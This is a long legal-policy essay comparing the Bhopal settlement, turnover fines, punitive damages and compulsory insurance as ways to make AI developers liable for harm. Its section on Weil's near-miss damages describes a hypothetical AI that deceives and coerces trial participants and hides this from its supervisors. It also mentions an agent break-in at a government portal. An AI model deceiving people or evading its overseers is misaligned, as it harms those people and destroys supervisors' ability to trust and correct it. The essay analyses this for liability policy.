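Turnover-based fines differ from the Delhi rule because the money goes to the state and they punish a breach of the rules even if nobody was hurt. This makes them better suited to deterrence than one would expect from the percentages. A developer with $40 billion in sales faces a maximum fine of $1.2 billion under the AI Act, much less than it would pay in damages for a $10 billion disaster. But a 20% chance each year of being caught and fined that amount is an expected loss of $240 million a year, compared with an expected loss of $100 million from a 1% chance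 of the disaster.

When competition regulators set fines, they start from sales of the product involved in the breach, which indicate the harm better than the whole company's sales do. The same method would suit AI, starting from the developer's revenue from the model that caused the harm.

### The American limit on punitive damages

American juries have long heard evidence of a defendant's wealth. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, roughly a year of its profits. In 2008 the Supreme Court applied a rule for maritime cases that limited the punitive damages to the amount of the compensation, about $500 million.

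In other cases, the limit comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal car crash. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for the $50,000 his policy covered, told him his assets were safe, and lost at trial. Campbell and his wife sued State Farm for fraud and bad faith, and were left with $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

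Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million award with two of the arguments discussed above, citing State Farm's "massive wealth" and testimony that the company would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The U.S. Supreme Court held that neither had anything to do with whether the award was reasonable for the harm to the Campbells. It said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and that courts may not punish a company for the hypothetical claims of people outside the case. The Utah court later reduced the award to about $9 million.

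Shernoff's *Punitive Damages in Insurance Bad-Faith Cases After State Farm v. Campbell*, from a law firm that sues insurers, points out that a defendant's wealth can still affect the size of an award within the constitutional limit but cannot justify one above it. If courts applied that limit to a supplement like the one at 5% of capacity, the large company's $9 billion, on top of $1 billion of compensation, would only just fall within it.

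### Weil's near-miss damages

The most developed proposal for higher damages in AI cases bases them on risk rather than the size of the enterprise. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. The developer would be bankrupt, the courts might no longer function, or everyone might be a victim. Since courts could not award damages after such a catastrophe, he proposes that they do so earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

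Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred injured participants, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

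Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one victim's punitive damages:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $2 billion. C_P is this victim's own loss, $100,000, and C_T is the total expected loss that courts can compensate, $10 million. C_P is a hundredth of C_T, so the victim receives a hundredth of N, or $20 million.

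The last fraction adjusts for how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophe. Weil measures this as an elasticity, E_P. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If they reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2. E_A is the average elasticity over all compensable injuries. If that average is 1, a victim whose injury has an elasticity of 0.2 receives $4 million instead of $20 million. A developer therefore pays most for accidents whose cause could also lead to a catastrophe, such as a model deceiving the people who supervise it.

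Juries would have to estimate N as a reasonable developer would have when training or releasing the model. Weil suggests testing the model for each route to catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that a model can take a given route, and a 4% chance that it would if it could, that route contributes a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. The total over all the routes tested is a minimum, because testers will miss some. Weil admits that these estimates are hard to make, but notes that a regulator needs them too, and before anything has gone wrong. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that juries' estimates could be quite inaccurate without spoiling the incentive, as long as they were not consistently too high or too low.

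Weil also discussed a simpler scheme there, by the economist Robin Hanson. It would multiply punitive damages by a set factor for each item an accident matched on a checklist of dangerous features, which would leave juries less discretion. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that many of the items, such as whether a system was improving itself, have no clear yes or no answer.

In the clinical trial example, the developer pays for the whole risk only if the lawsuit is certain. If there is a 10% chance that the system's deception hurts anyone and comes to light, the expected cost of a $2 billion award is $200 million, a tenth of what the developer should pay. The formula can correct this because C_T is an *expected* loss, so C_T falls to $1 million and each victim's award rises to $200 million. The total award is then $20 billion, which few developers could pay.

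Weil's proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could cover harms up to 1,000 times the most a company can insure. If that maximum is $10 billion, they could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe. With ten near misses per catastrophe, they could cover only $100 billion. He concedes that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release.

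Weil's proposal faces considerable legal obstacles. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil does not expect judges to drop that requirement on their own, though a state legislature could. His award is 200 times the compensation, well above the 145-to-1 ratio that the Supreme Court rejected. The Court does allow judges to consider potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim millions. But a catastrophe would mostly hurt people other than the plaintiff, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case.

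Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court because it would warn companies. A legislature could also set large civil penalties for releasing a dangerous model. Judges compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct, so these penalties would make a large award easier to defend.

Under Weil's scheme, greater wealth or insurance reduces the punitive damages a developer pays for a near miss, rather than increasing damages as wealth does under the Delhi rule. A company that can show it has $100 billion of insurance owes ordinary damages for harms up to that amount, and only the risks above it count towards N.

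### Hiding the warning signs

A company that owes $2 billion for a near miss and $10 million for an ordinary accident has a strong reason to keep any incident from looking like a near miss. It might train a model to avoid the small, visible kinds of deception without making it more honest. Weil calls this "Goodharting", after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people try to score well on it.

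He replies that reducing the small harms alone would not reduce punitive damages. If the developer of the clinical trial system halves the number of victims but does nothing about the catastrophic risk, C_T falls to $5 million. Each of the 50 remaining victims then receives $40 million, and the total is still $2 billion. The developer can lower punitive damages only by reducing N or by preventing every compensable injury. He would also weight the elasticities heavily, so that the largest awards go to injuries that a developer cannot easily prevent without also reducing the catastrophic risk.

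This answers the worry about partial fixes, but the exception for preventing every injury is large. The developer saves nothing by preventing the first 99 injuries, then saves $2 billion by preventing the last. It could save the same amount by concealing all of the injuries. Weil lists this kind of gaming as a failure he worries about, but his formula has no penalty for concealment.

In the break-in at the Australian portal, the agent did little damage but could plausibly have done much more, so the incident resembles Weil's near misses. Australia learned of it only because OpenAI reported it, and under Weil's rule that report could have cost the company billions of dollars. Arlen's higher payment for companies that fail to monitor and report would suit this case, because a developer would pay less for a near miss it disclosed than for one somebody else discovered.

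Settlements are another way to keep near misses quiet. A participant with $100,000 of injuries might accept $5 million and sign a confidentiality agreement. Arlen's survey discusses a remedy that also deals with the windfall to victims. The company pays the full sum, the victim keeps the compensation, and the state takes the rest. The parties could avoid the state's share by settling secretly, so Shavell proposed that courts refuse to enforce unregistered settlements. A victim who had been paid in secret could then sue the company again.

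### The capacity of an AI developer

The Delhi judges had in mind a chemical manufacturer, whose assets, sales and profits would usually tell much the same story about its size. For a frontier developer they can differ enormously. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Investors value the company in the hundreds of billions. With $800 billion as a round figure for that value, damages at 5% of capacity would be:

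| Measure of capacity | Amount | Damages at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Market value (assumed) | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| Annualized revenue | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Operating profit | None | Nothing |

Whether the rule deters at all depends on how it measures the company's size. In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, the company would buy the $20 million precaution only if it expected a bill of at least $4 billion. The bill would be ten times that if damages were scaled to market value, but too low if they were scaled to revenue.

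Market value is the best guide to what the owners have to lose, because it includes the profits they hope for, but it is a poor guide to what victims could collect. The shares belong to the investors, so the company can turn its value into cash only by borrowing or selling new shares, and after a disaster lenders and investors would offer much less. Revenue is steadier, but a company that spends more than it earns has already committed the money to computers and staff. The judges in the Oleum gas case treated an enterprise's "magnitude" and "capacity" as the same thing, but such a company can be huge and still have only a modest capacity to pay a judgment.

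Losses also weaken the link between size and care. Evans and Gilpatric's model, which Trout discusses, assumes that a company's profits cluster around one likely result. The two recognise that a company launching a major new product may instead either succeed greatly or fail, and that its care then often does not rise steadily with its assets. A developer in that position might spend an extra $10 billion to reach the market first.

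For Google DeepMind, courts would have to decide whether to measure the capacity of the lab or of its parent, Alphabet, which made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, most of it from advertising. If courts counted the whole group, Google would owe far more than OpenAI for an identical accident with an identical model, although the advertising business did nothing to make the model more dangerous. If damages were set at 5% of revenue, a start-up with $50 million in sales that published a powerful model for anyone to download would owe $2.5 million, however much harm the copies did.

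## The 1989 settlement of $470 million

UCC and the Indian government bargained for three years before the Supreme Court chose a figure between their last two positions. No court ever decided what UCC owed for Bhopal based on either the company's size or the victims' losses. The Supreme Court's order of February 1989 ended every civil claim over the gas leak, including those of victims whom nobody had consulted.

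### The government as sole claimant

After the leak, American injury lawyers signed up thousands of survivors as clients. According to Bhopal Medical Appeal's *A Timeline of the Criminal Case Outstanding Against Union Carbide*, the Indian government took control of the claims by emergency decree on 20 February 1985. Parliament passed the Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster (Processing of Claims) Act on 29 March. The Act gave the government the exclusive right to sue for the victims, in India or abroad, and to settle their claims. Officials working under the Act would then decide what each victim received.

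There was a good argument for having the state sue on behalf of all the victims. Most were poor and many were too ill to work, so few could have paid for a lawsuit against a multinational. A single claimant could also bargain with UCC on more equal terms than thousands of separate families could. Lawyers call this role *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"), meaning that the state protects people who cannot protect themselves.

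But the government had interests that the victims did not share. Its agencies had licensed and inspected the plant, so a trial might have exposed their failures. It wanted foreign companies to invest in India. It also held 22% of UCIL through two public bodies, the Life Insurance Corporation of India and the Unit Trust of India. UCIL paid $45 million of the $470 million. If its shareholders bore that cost in proportion to their holdings, the two public bodies supplied about $10 million of the compensation.

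Victims challenged the Act as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court of India upheld it in *Charan Lal Sahu vs. Union of India* in December 1989, ten months after the settlement. The court reasoned that the government was not judging its own cause, because it only argued for the victims and the courts would decide. It added that the government was suing UCC, not UCIL. Even if a conflict of interest remained, the court reasoned, the government could act under the doctrine of necessity, which lets someone with a conflict act when nobody else can.

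This reasoning leaves out the power to settle. A lawyer who can settle a case helps to decide its value, which would otherwise be left to the judge. Parliament could have given that power to an independent trustee with no shares in UCIL and no licensing decisions to defend.

The judges did find one serious fault. The government had not told the victims about the proposed settlement, which it should have done because the Act required it to have "due regard" to their views. The judges wrote that it is sometimes permissible "to do a little wrong" in order "to do a great right", and they let the settlement stand because the victims needed the money and could still object at a review hearing.

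### Three years of offers

UCC made its first large offer in March 1986, while the case was still before Keenan. It reached a tentative $350 million deal with the victims' American lawyers that would have covered everyone injured, including people who had not sued, the Los Angeles Times reported. According to Time, the lawyers accepted because they feared that the case would go to India, where UCIL's $80 million in assets, rather than UCC's $10.6 billion, would limit any judgment. The Indian government called the offer "totally unacceptable". In May, Keenan ruled that no settlement was possible without India's approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Sets Deadline for Carbide to Pick Site of Bhopal Trial*.

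The next reported deal came in November 1987, after Judge Deo in Bhopal had pressed both sides to settle. Unnamed sources said UCC would pay $500 million over ten years, but the company denied that it had a firm agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide May Pay $500 Million*. The talks failed. Deo told the court, "My heart is bleeding for the gas victims," according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Settlement Reached in Bhopal Gas Case; Pretrial Proceedings to Resume*. The Los Angeles Times' *Bhopal Gas Case* reported that UCC tried in June 1988 to bypass the government and settle with individual victims, although the Bhopal Act gave only the government the power to settle.

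By February 1989 both sides were before the Supreme Court, appealing against the order for interim compensation. The judges asked to see all the earlier offers. UCC's lawyer, Fali Nariman, said the company would stand by its $350 million offer and add interest, but go no higher than $426 million. The Attorney General said anything below $500 million would be unreasonable. Both agreed to let the judges choose the figure.

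Because the offers came at different times, the table converts each to its March 1986 value at 7% annual interest, roughly the rate at which UCC's $350 million grew to $426 million. The value for the 1987 deal is based on an assumed schedule of ten equal payments starting after a year.

| Date | Offer or demand | Value in March 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1986 | UCC's tentative deal, $350 million | $350 million |
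| March 1986 | India's private target, $700 million to $1 billion | $700 million to $1 billion |
| September 1986 | India's claim in Bhopal, $3.3 billion | $3.2 billion |
| November 1987 | Reported deal, $500 million over ten years | $314 million |
| June 1988 | UCC's plan for individual settlements, under $350 million | Under $301 million |
| February 1989 | UCC's last offer, $426 million | $350 million |
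| February 1989 | India's last demand, $500 million | $410 million |
| February 1989 | The Court's figure, $470 million | $386 million |

Allowing for interest, UCC had not raised its offer in three years. The final sum was only about a tenth more than the deal India had rejected in 1986, and India had given up most of its target. The suit for $3.3 billion seems to have had little effect on the settlement amount.

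The Supreme Court promised to reopen the settlement if anyone showed that UCC had offered more than $470 million as an "out-right down payment". This wording excluded the reported 1987 deal, which spread $500 million over ten years. The exclusion was reasonable because that deal was worth only about $350 million at the time.

### The Court's estimate of the harm

The Supreme Court of India gave its reasons eleven weeks later, on 4 May, in *Union Carbide Corporation v Union of India* (1989). Its main reason was urgency. Thousands of victims lacked food and medicine, and a trial would have led to appeals in India and then a fight over enforcement in the United States. The court declined to decide how far a multinational should be liable for dangerous technology because it did not want to delay immediate relief for the sake of "the uncertain promises of the law".

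They also tried to show that $470 million, or about Rs 750 crore, was a fair amount. For a fatal road accident, an Indian court would typically have awarded Rs 80,000 to Rs 100,000 for an adult with an income like the victims', and Rs 15,000 to Rs 30,000 for a child. At those rates, compensation for all the Bhopal deaths would have totaled less than Rs 20 crore, or $12.5 million. When the High Court ordered interim compensation in 1988, it had valued each death at Rs 200,000, citing the Delhi rule that damages should reflect the size of the enterprise. The Supreme Court's average was slightly higher, at Rs 233,000, or about $14,600. The Delhi rule therefore produced awards at Bhopal that were only two or three times the typical award for an adult killed in a road accident.

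The judges multiplied rates like these by an estimated number of victims in each category. They set aside Rs 25 crore for medical facilities and divided the rest among 205,000 expected claims. The Supreme Court of India compared those estimates with the official count of October 2022 when it ruled on the government's last petition. The final column gives the rounded extra amount needed at the 1989 rates, with surpluses as negative numbers.

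| Category | Assumed in 1989 | Counted by October 2022 | Extra needed (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,000 | 5,479 | 58 |
| Permanent disability | 30,000 | 5,125 | −206 |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 34,343 | 72 |
| Most severe injuries | 2,000 | 23 | −79 |
| Minor injuries | 50,000 | 527,727 | 955 |
| Lost property | 50,000 | 555 | −74 |
| Lost livestock | 50,000 | 233 | −50 |
| Total | 205,000 | 573,485 | 675 |

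Without the minor injuries, the settlement would have had a surplus of Rs 280 crore at these rates. That fits UCC's argument that the government created the shortfall by widening the category. But the surplus depends on the drop in permanent disabilities from 30,000 to about 5,000, and victims' groups have long disputed how officials classified injuries. By 1991 the officials had found only 40 people with total permanent disability, a count that one of the victims' lawyers mocked as implying that UCC had overpaid.

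If the officials wrongly recorded 24,875 permanently disabled people as having minor injuries, correcting the error would bring the number of permanent disabilities back to 30,000 and, at the 1989 rates, add about Rs 157 crore to the shortfall.

### Dollars per victim

The $470 million settlement averages about $4,480 for each of the 105,000 dead and injured the judges assumed, but $820 for each of the 572,697 counted by 2022. That $820 is about $2,200 in 2026 prices if American prices have risen 2.65-fold since 1989. Both averages assume that none of the money went to claims for property and livestock.

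A critical article from February 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Union Carbide’s Bhopal Settlement Is a Disaster in Itself*, compared the settlement with two American cases. Johns-Manville had agreed to pay $2.5 billion to 60,000 people harmed by asbestos. A. H. Robins had agreed to pay $2.9 billion to 195,000 women who had used its Dalkon Shield contraceptive. If UCC had paid the same average amounts, its bill would have been:

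| | Per person | For the 105,000 assumed in 1989 | For the 572,697 counted by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalkon Shield | $14,900 | $1.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Asbestos | $41,700 | $4.4 billion | $23.9 billion |

These totals assume that the mix of mild and severe injuries was similar in all three cases. That is doubtful for Bhopal, where officials classed 92% of the victims as having minor injuries, so the totals may be too high. They may also be too low, because both American companies were in bankruptcy and their victims received only what the companies could pay. UCC could not have paid the largest totals either. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) cites an estimate that American asbestos awards would have cost UCC more than the $10 billion it was worth and insured for.

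Most of the gap comes from the difference in incomes. Broughton puts India's output per person in 1984 at $1,000, when the American figure was about $17,000. Dividing the Dalkon Shield average by 17 gives about $870, close to the $820 at Bhopal. The settlement was therefore about what a system that values an injury by the victim's earnings would produce, and UCC's lawyers had based their figures on Indian living standards.

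At the Dalkon Shield rate, the harm to the later count of victims comes to about $8.5 billion, of which UCC paid about 5.5%. A manager who had foreseen a $470 million bill would have paid at most $2.35 million a year for a precaution that cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If the expected bill had been $8.5 billion, the same precaution would have been worth more than $42 million a year.

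The settlement cost UCC less than $470 million. The critical Los Angeles Times article reported that insurance would cover about $200 million and a reserve fund another $250 million, leaving $20 million to come out of the company's record 1988 profit of $720 million. The article treated the $20 million as UCC's real cost, but the reserve was also the shareholders' money, so they lost about $270 million after insurance.

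### The review and the wait for payment

Five judges heard the victims when reviewing the settlement. The main opinion, by Venkatachalliah (1991) in *Union Carbide Corporation v. Union of India*, upheld the $470 million but restored the criminal cases because nobody had given a good reason for dropping charges over so many deaths. Sheila Jasanoff, who taught law and science policy at Cornell University, called the ruling "a tightrope act" in The Christian Science Monitor's *India Affirms Bhopal Settlement, Reopens Carbide's Criminal Case*.

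Victims' groups objected that the settlement had no reopener clause, which would have let them ask for more money if new illnesses appeared. The judges accepted that gas injuries could take years to show, but held that a settlement could be valid without one. Instead, they told the government to provide eight years of insurance for about 100,000 people who had no symptoms yet. They also called on UCC and UCIL to pay for a hospital with at least 500 beds.

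If the fund ran out, the government would have to make up the difference. Justice Ahmadi, one of the five judges, dissented on this point. The majority's solution protected victims, but it meant that Indian taxpayers would pay for any harm beyond the estimate, and UCC would pay nothing more for victims who came forward after 1989.

Overturning the settlement also carried a risk for the victims. Venkatachalliah held that UCC would then be entitled to take its money back with interest, once it renewed its promise to keep $3 billion in assets available for a judgment. The victims would have had to restart the case, seven years after the leak, without the settlement money.

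UCC paid on time in 1989, but the money did not reach the victims quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm’s Immunity*, the 1991 ruling freed it for distribution. This was more than two and a half years after the judges had called the need for relief urgent. Officials then had to process hundreds of thousands of claims. Broughton reports that by October 2003, families of the dead had received an average of $2,200. The judges had allowed for $14,600 per death, and the fall of the rupee explains part of the difference.

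The rupee's fall increased the fund's value in rupees, because UCC had paid in dollars. With interest and exchange-rate gains, about Rs 1,503 crore remained in 2004, after officials had paid out Rs 1,549 crore. The Supreme Court ordered officials to divide the remainder among everyone whose claim they had accepted, which roughly doubled each person's compensation. In total, officials paid about Rs 3,058 crore, an average of some Rs 53,000 per claimant.

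### The petition for more money

In 2010 the Indian government petitioned to reopen the settlement. The highest of its three calculations put the claim at Rs 7,845 crore, about $1.7 billion. By 2022, inflation, interest and new spending had raised this to Rs 13,999 crore, more than a third of which would have repaid the authorities for relief and rehabilitation. Several interest groups and the government of Madhya Pradesh, Bhopal's state, sought to join the case with a demand for $8.1 billion, according to The Open University's *Bhopal 2023*.

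The government asked the judges to "top up" the settlement without setting it aside, so that it could keep the $470 million and avoid a trial. The Supreme Court of India answered in March 2023 that no legal principle allowed this. A settlement was either valid or void for fraud, and the government had not alleged fraud. (Some victims' groups had, describing a "midnight settlement", but the judges rejected that account because the Court had held several hearings.)

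The government's record also counted against it. It had not asked for a review in 1989 and later opposed victims who wanted more. It had told the Court that the fund paid claimants more than they could reasonably have won at trial. It had never bought the insurance that the 1991 ruling required, a failure the judges called "gross negligence", and Rs 50 crore of the fund was still unspent.

The ruling is hard to fault under contract law. A company that pays for a final settlement should be able to rely on it, since otherwise companies would have little reason to settle. But the government was responsible for most of these failures, and the victims had not chosen it to represent them. The Leaflet reported that survivors' leaders called the decision a "judicial assault" on their rights.

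The judges were less convincing when they treated the surplus as evidence that $470 million had been enough. Much of the surplus came from the rupee's fall and from years of interest on money that victims had not received. Their comparison with ordinary Indian awards is better evidence. With the second payment included, claimants had received almost six times what victims of motor accidents would get.

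### The case for settling

The settlement looks better when compared with what India could realistically have won at trial. In 1988 the High Court had estimated that the government would obtain at least Rs 500 crore at trial for deaths and serious injuries, and the settlement was 50% more than that. UCC denied liability and argued that each victim would have to prove their own injuries, which Venkatachalliah said would be "a struggle with infinity". Fifty judges each hearing one claimant a day for 200 days a year would have needed 57 years to hear the 573,485 claims counted by 2022.

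If India had won at trial, it would still have had to enforce the judgment in New York. Chief Justice Misra warned in 1991 that if Indian judges decided the case using absolute liability, UCC could challenge the award in New York for lack of due process. The dispute over the Ecuadorian judgment against Chevron later showed how long and costly enforcement can be.

Suppose a trial, appeals and enforcement had taken another ten years, with no interest on the award. At a discount rate of 8%, the full $3.3 billion would have been worth about $1.5 billion in 1989, so India would have needed at least a 31% chance of collecting it to do better than $470 million. An award of $1 billion would have been worth only $463 million, even if payment had been certain. The settlement was therefore reasonable unless India had a good chance of winning far more than its courts usually awarded.

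India could still have negotiated better terms. Nariman pointed to an American pollution statute that required settlements to include a reopener clause. India had no such law, but it could have asked for a clause that adjusted the payment to the number of victims. At the judges' 1989 rates, the later count would have added Rs 675 crore, or about $420 million at the exchange rate of the time. UCC would have resisted, because it would have lost the certainty it was paying for and the Indian government would have controlled the count. An independent panel to verify claims and an upper limit on the extra payment might have met both objections.

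### Governments that want AI investment

Critics suspected in 1989 that India had settled cheaply to avoid frightening foreign investors. No direct proof supports this, and the difficulty of the case is enough to explain the low settlement. But India did have a motive to reassure investors. Broughton describes how, when the American chemical company DuPont negotiated over a nylon plant in India, it won a clause in its investment agreement that freed it from all liability for accidents. Protesters in Goa and later financial concerns stopped the project, so nobody tested the clause.

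Governments now compete for AI investment in the same way. In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend $15 billion on an AI data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, the city of the 2020 styrene leak. Suppose an American developer's model did serious harm in a country seeking such investment, and a trial would bring the victims $1 billion. If the government thought a trial would add ten percentage points to the chance of losing a project worth $5 billion to its economy, it would expect the country to be better off with any settlement over $500 million. The victims could lose half their claim to protect a project that mainly benefits other people.

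This danger is greatest when the government is the only claimant. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, British Columbia is suing OpenAI alongside the families, not in place of them. In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, when private plaintiffs already had more than 20 suits pending against the company (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). A state that sues alongside victims can normally settle only its own claims, so injured people can continue their own suits if they think the state has accepted too little.

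An early bulk settlement would also be harder to price for harm caused by AI than it was for Bhopal. The judges in 1989 knew when the gas had escaped and which neighbourhoods it had reached, but they still underestimated the number of dead and injured by a factor of more than five. If a model helped criminals steal the medical records of millions of people, some victims might not suffer fraud or blackmail for years, so a government that settled in the first year would have to guess how many such victims there would be.

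### What AI companies have paid so far

The largest AI settlement with public terms is Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of books. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, call it the biggest copyright settlement in history. It provides about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, more than the Bhopal settlement provided per person, even after adjusting for inflation.

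The main reason is that American copyright law sets a range of damages in advance. A court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a company deliberately copied, without proof of the author's loss. For 500,000 books, the range is $375 million to $75 billion, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle. Indian law had no similar scale for deaths or lung injuries.

The procedure also gave authors more protection than the Bhopal victims had. The case was a class action, so the judge had to examine the terms. He questioned them before giving preliminary approval, and authors could object or leave the class and sue separately. The agreement releases only claims over past conduct involving a list of named books, not claims over what Anthropic's models produce. The Bhopal order ended all future claims over the leak as well as existing ones, and it required the Indian government to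 defend any later suits against UCC.

Much less is public in personal injury cases. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle suits by families who blamed it for suicides and other harm to teenagers, but the parties did not publish the terms. Settling also kept the evidence from a jury, which may benefit AI companies greatly. VandeHei and Allen point out that the companies' own warnings and internal files could help plaintiffs prove that they foresaw the danger.

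Private settlements can suit grieving families, who may want to avoid a trial. But such settlements weaken deterrence, because other developers cannot learn from the Character.AI settlement how much they would have to pay for a similar death.

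## Ability to pay and compulsory insurance

UCC could easily afford the $470 million it paid in 1989. Whether it could have paid a much larger judgment matters for deterrence, because damages beyond a company's means give it no further reason to take care. A company's ability to pay depends on what it still owns at the time of the judgment and how much of the damages its insurers have agreed to cover.

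### UCC's money

UCC made $341 million in 1984 on sales of $9.5 billion, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Union Carbide sets aside $37M for ‘costs’*. Its annual profit had fallen from $890 million in 1980 to $79 million in 1983. Time's 1986 figure for its assets was about $10.6 billion, though it also had debts. Time's *A Calamity for Union Carbide* reported Wall Street speculation that UCC might file for bankruptcy to avoid some of the damages, as the asbestos maker Manville had done in 1982. UCC denied considering this.

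The company said early in 1985 that its insurance would compensate the victims. The cover turned out to be about $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times. That would have paid very different shares of the possible bills:

| Possible bill | Amount | Share covered by insurance | Could UCC have paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1989 settlement | $470 million | 43% | Yes |
| India's claim | $3.3 billion | 6% | Probably, by borrowing and selling businesses |
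| The later count of victims at the Dalkon Shield average | $8.5 billion | 2% | Probably not in full |

The settlement cut UCC's 1988 net income by only 8%. Los Angeles Times' *Union Carbide Corp* (1989) gives the figure as $662 million, after a Bhopal charge of $58 million. The settlement's critics had expected it to take $20 million out of that year's profit.

### The takeover fight

UCC's ability to pay changed greatly while the victims waited for a court. In December 1985 GAF, a smaller chemical company, tried to buy UCC against the board's wishes. GAF planned to borrow the money and was expected to repay it by selling UCC's consumer brands, including Eveready batteries and Glad wrap.

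On 2 January 1986, the day before a hearing in New York on whether to send the victims' case to India, UCC's board adopted a similar plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide in Drastic Bid to Rebuff GAF* (1986), the company would buy back 38.8 million shares, 55% of the total, paying $20 in cash and $65 in securities for each. It would also sell the consumer brands and give shareholders whatever they fetched above their book value of $1.1 billion. UCC's president, Alec Flamm, said the company would take the business and "distribute it to our shareholders instead of the raider's shareholders".

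The buyback was worth $3.3 billion, the same sum India would claim for the victims that September. About $780 million of it was cash. UCC assumed in its documents that the brands would sell for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, which would send shareholders another $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion.

UCC also hurt the victims' position by paying for part of the buyback in securities, which turned shareholders into lenders. In a bankruptcy, shareholders get nothing until all creditors, including accident victims, have been paid, but lenders share the assets with victims or come ahead of them. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and $4 billion in debts, and victims win a $10 billion judgment. If all creditors rank equally, the victims collect about $7.1 billion. If the company has first paid its shareholders $2 billion in cash and given them $2.5 billion in notes, the victims collect about $4.8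 billion.

UCC sold more businesses over the following months. In April it announced another $1 billion of sales, partly to pay off debt from the takeover fight (Los Angeles Times, *Union Carbide Plans to Sell Off $1 Billion More of Assets*, 1986). It later put its agricultural division up for sale (Los Angeles Times, *Carbide to Sell Agriculture Division to Help Pay Debts*).

GAF's bid is sufficient to explain all this. A source at UCC said the plan left enough value in the company to meet any claims, but securities analysts warned that the company would find it harder to absorb a large Bhopal judgment. The victims had no vote on the plan, and its effect on them was the same whatever the motive.

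### The freeze and the $3 billion undertaking

Indian politicians noticed the sales. In July 1986 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked what the government was doing to avoid "winning a case against a bankrupt company". The government sued in Bhopal in September and asked the court to stop UCC from disposing of its assets.

Judge G. S. Patel granted a temporary freeze on 17 November, though The Leaflet dates it to 17 October. He soon let UCC pay its dividend and debts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India will allow Carbide to pay dividends* (1986), but kept the ban on asset sales. UCC then offered to keep $3 billion in assets available for a judgment if he lifted the ban on the rest, and he agreed on 30 November. One American legal note puts the sum at $3.1 billion. According to a press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, the judge would choose a valuer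 from lists supplied by the two sides, and the valuer had to certify every three months that UCC still had the assets.

The compromise probably served the victims better than a complete freeze would have. UCC wanted to sell assets to redeem $2.5 billion of expensive debt, which it said threatened its survival. If the freeze had bankrupted the company, the victims would have had to compete with its lenders for what was left. The Supreme Court's 1989 order released UCC from the undertaking once it had paid the settlement.

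Victims who sue an AI developer in an American federal court may not get this protection. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment just to protect a claim for damages. Victims can ask a court to reverse some transfers that left a company insolvent, but by then the money may be hard to recover.

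### India's compulsory insurance law

India's Parliament responded to Bhopal and the Delhi ruling with *The Public Liability Insurance Act, 1991* (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 1991). The Act requires anyone who handles more than a specified quantity of a listed hazardous substance to buy insurance before starting work. After an accident, they owe fixed sums, called relief, to victims outside their workforce, who do not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

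Victims apply to the Collector, the government's chief official in the district, who should try to decide within three months. The insurer then has 30 days to pay. If the policy is too small, an Environmental Relief Fund contributes, and the owner must pay whatever the award requires. Victims can still sue for full compensation, but the court deducts any relief already paid. Since 1992 the Collector has also been able to stop an owner from disposing of property to avoid paying, a power that would have been useful against UCC.

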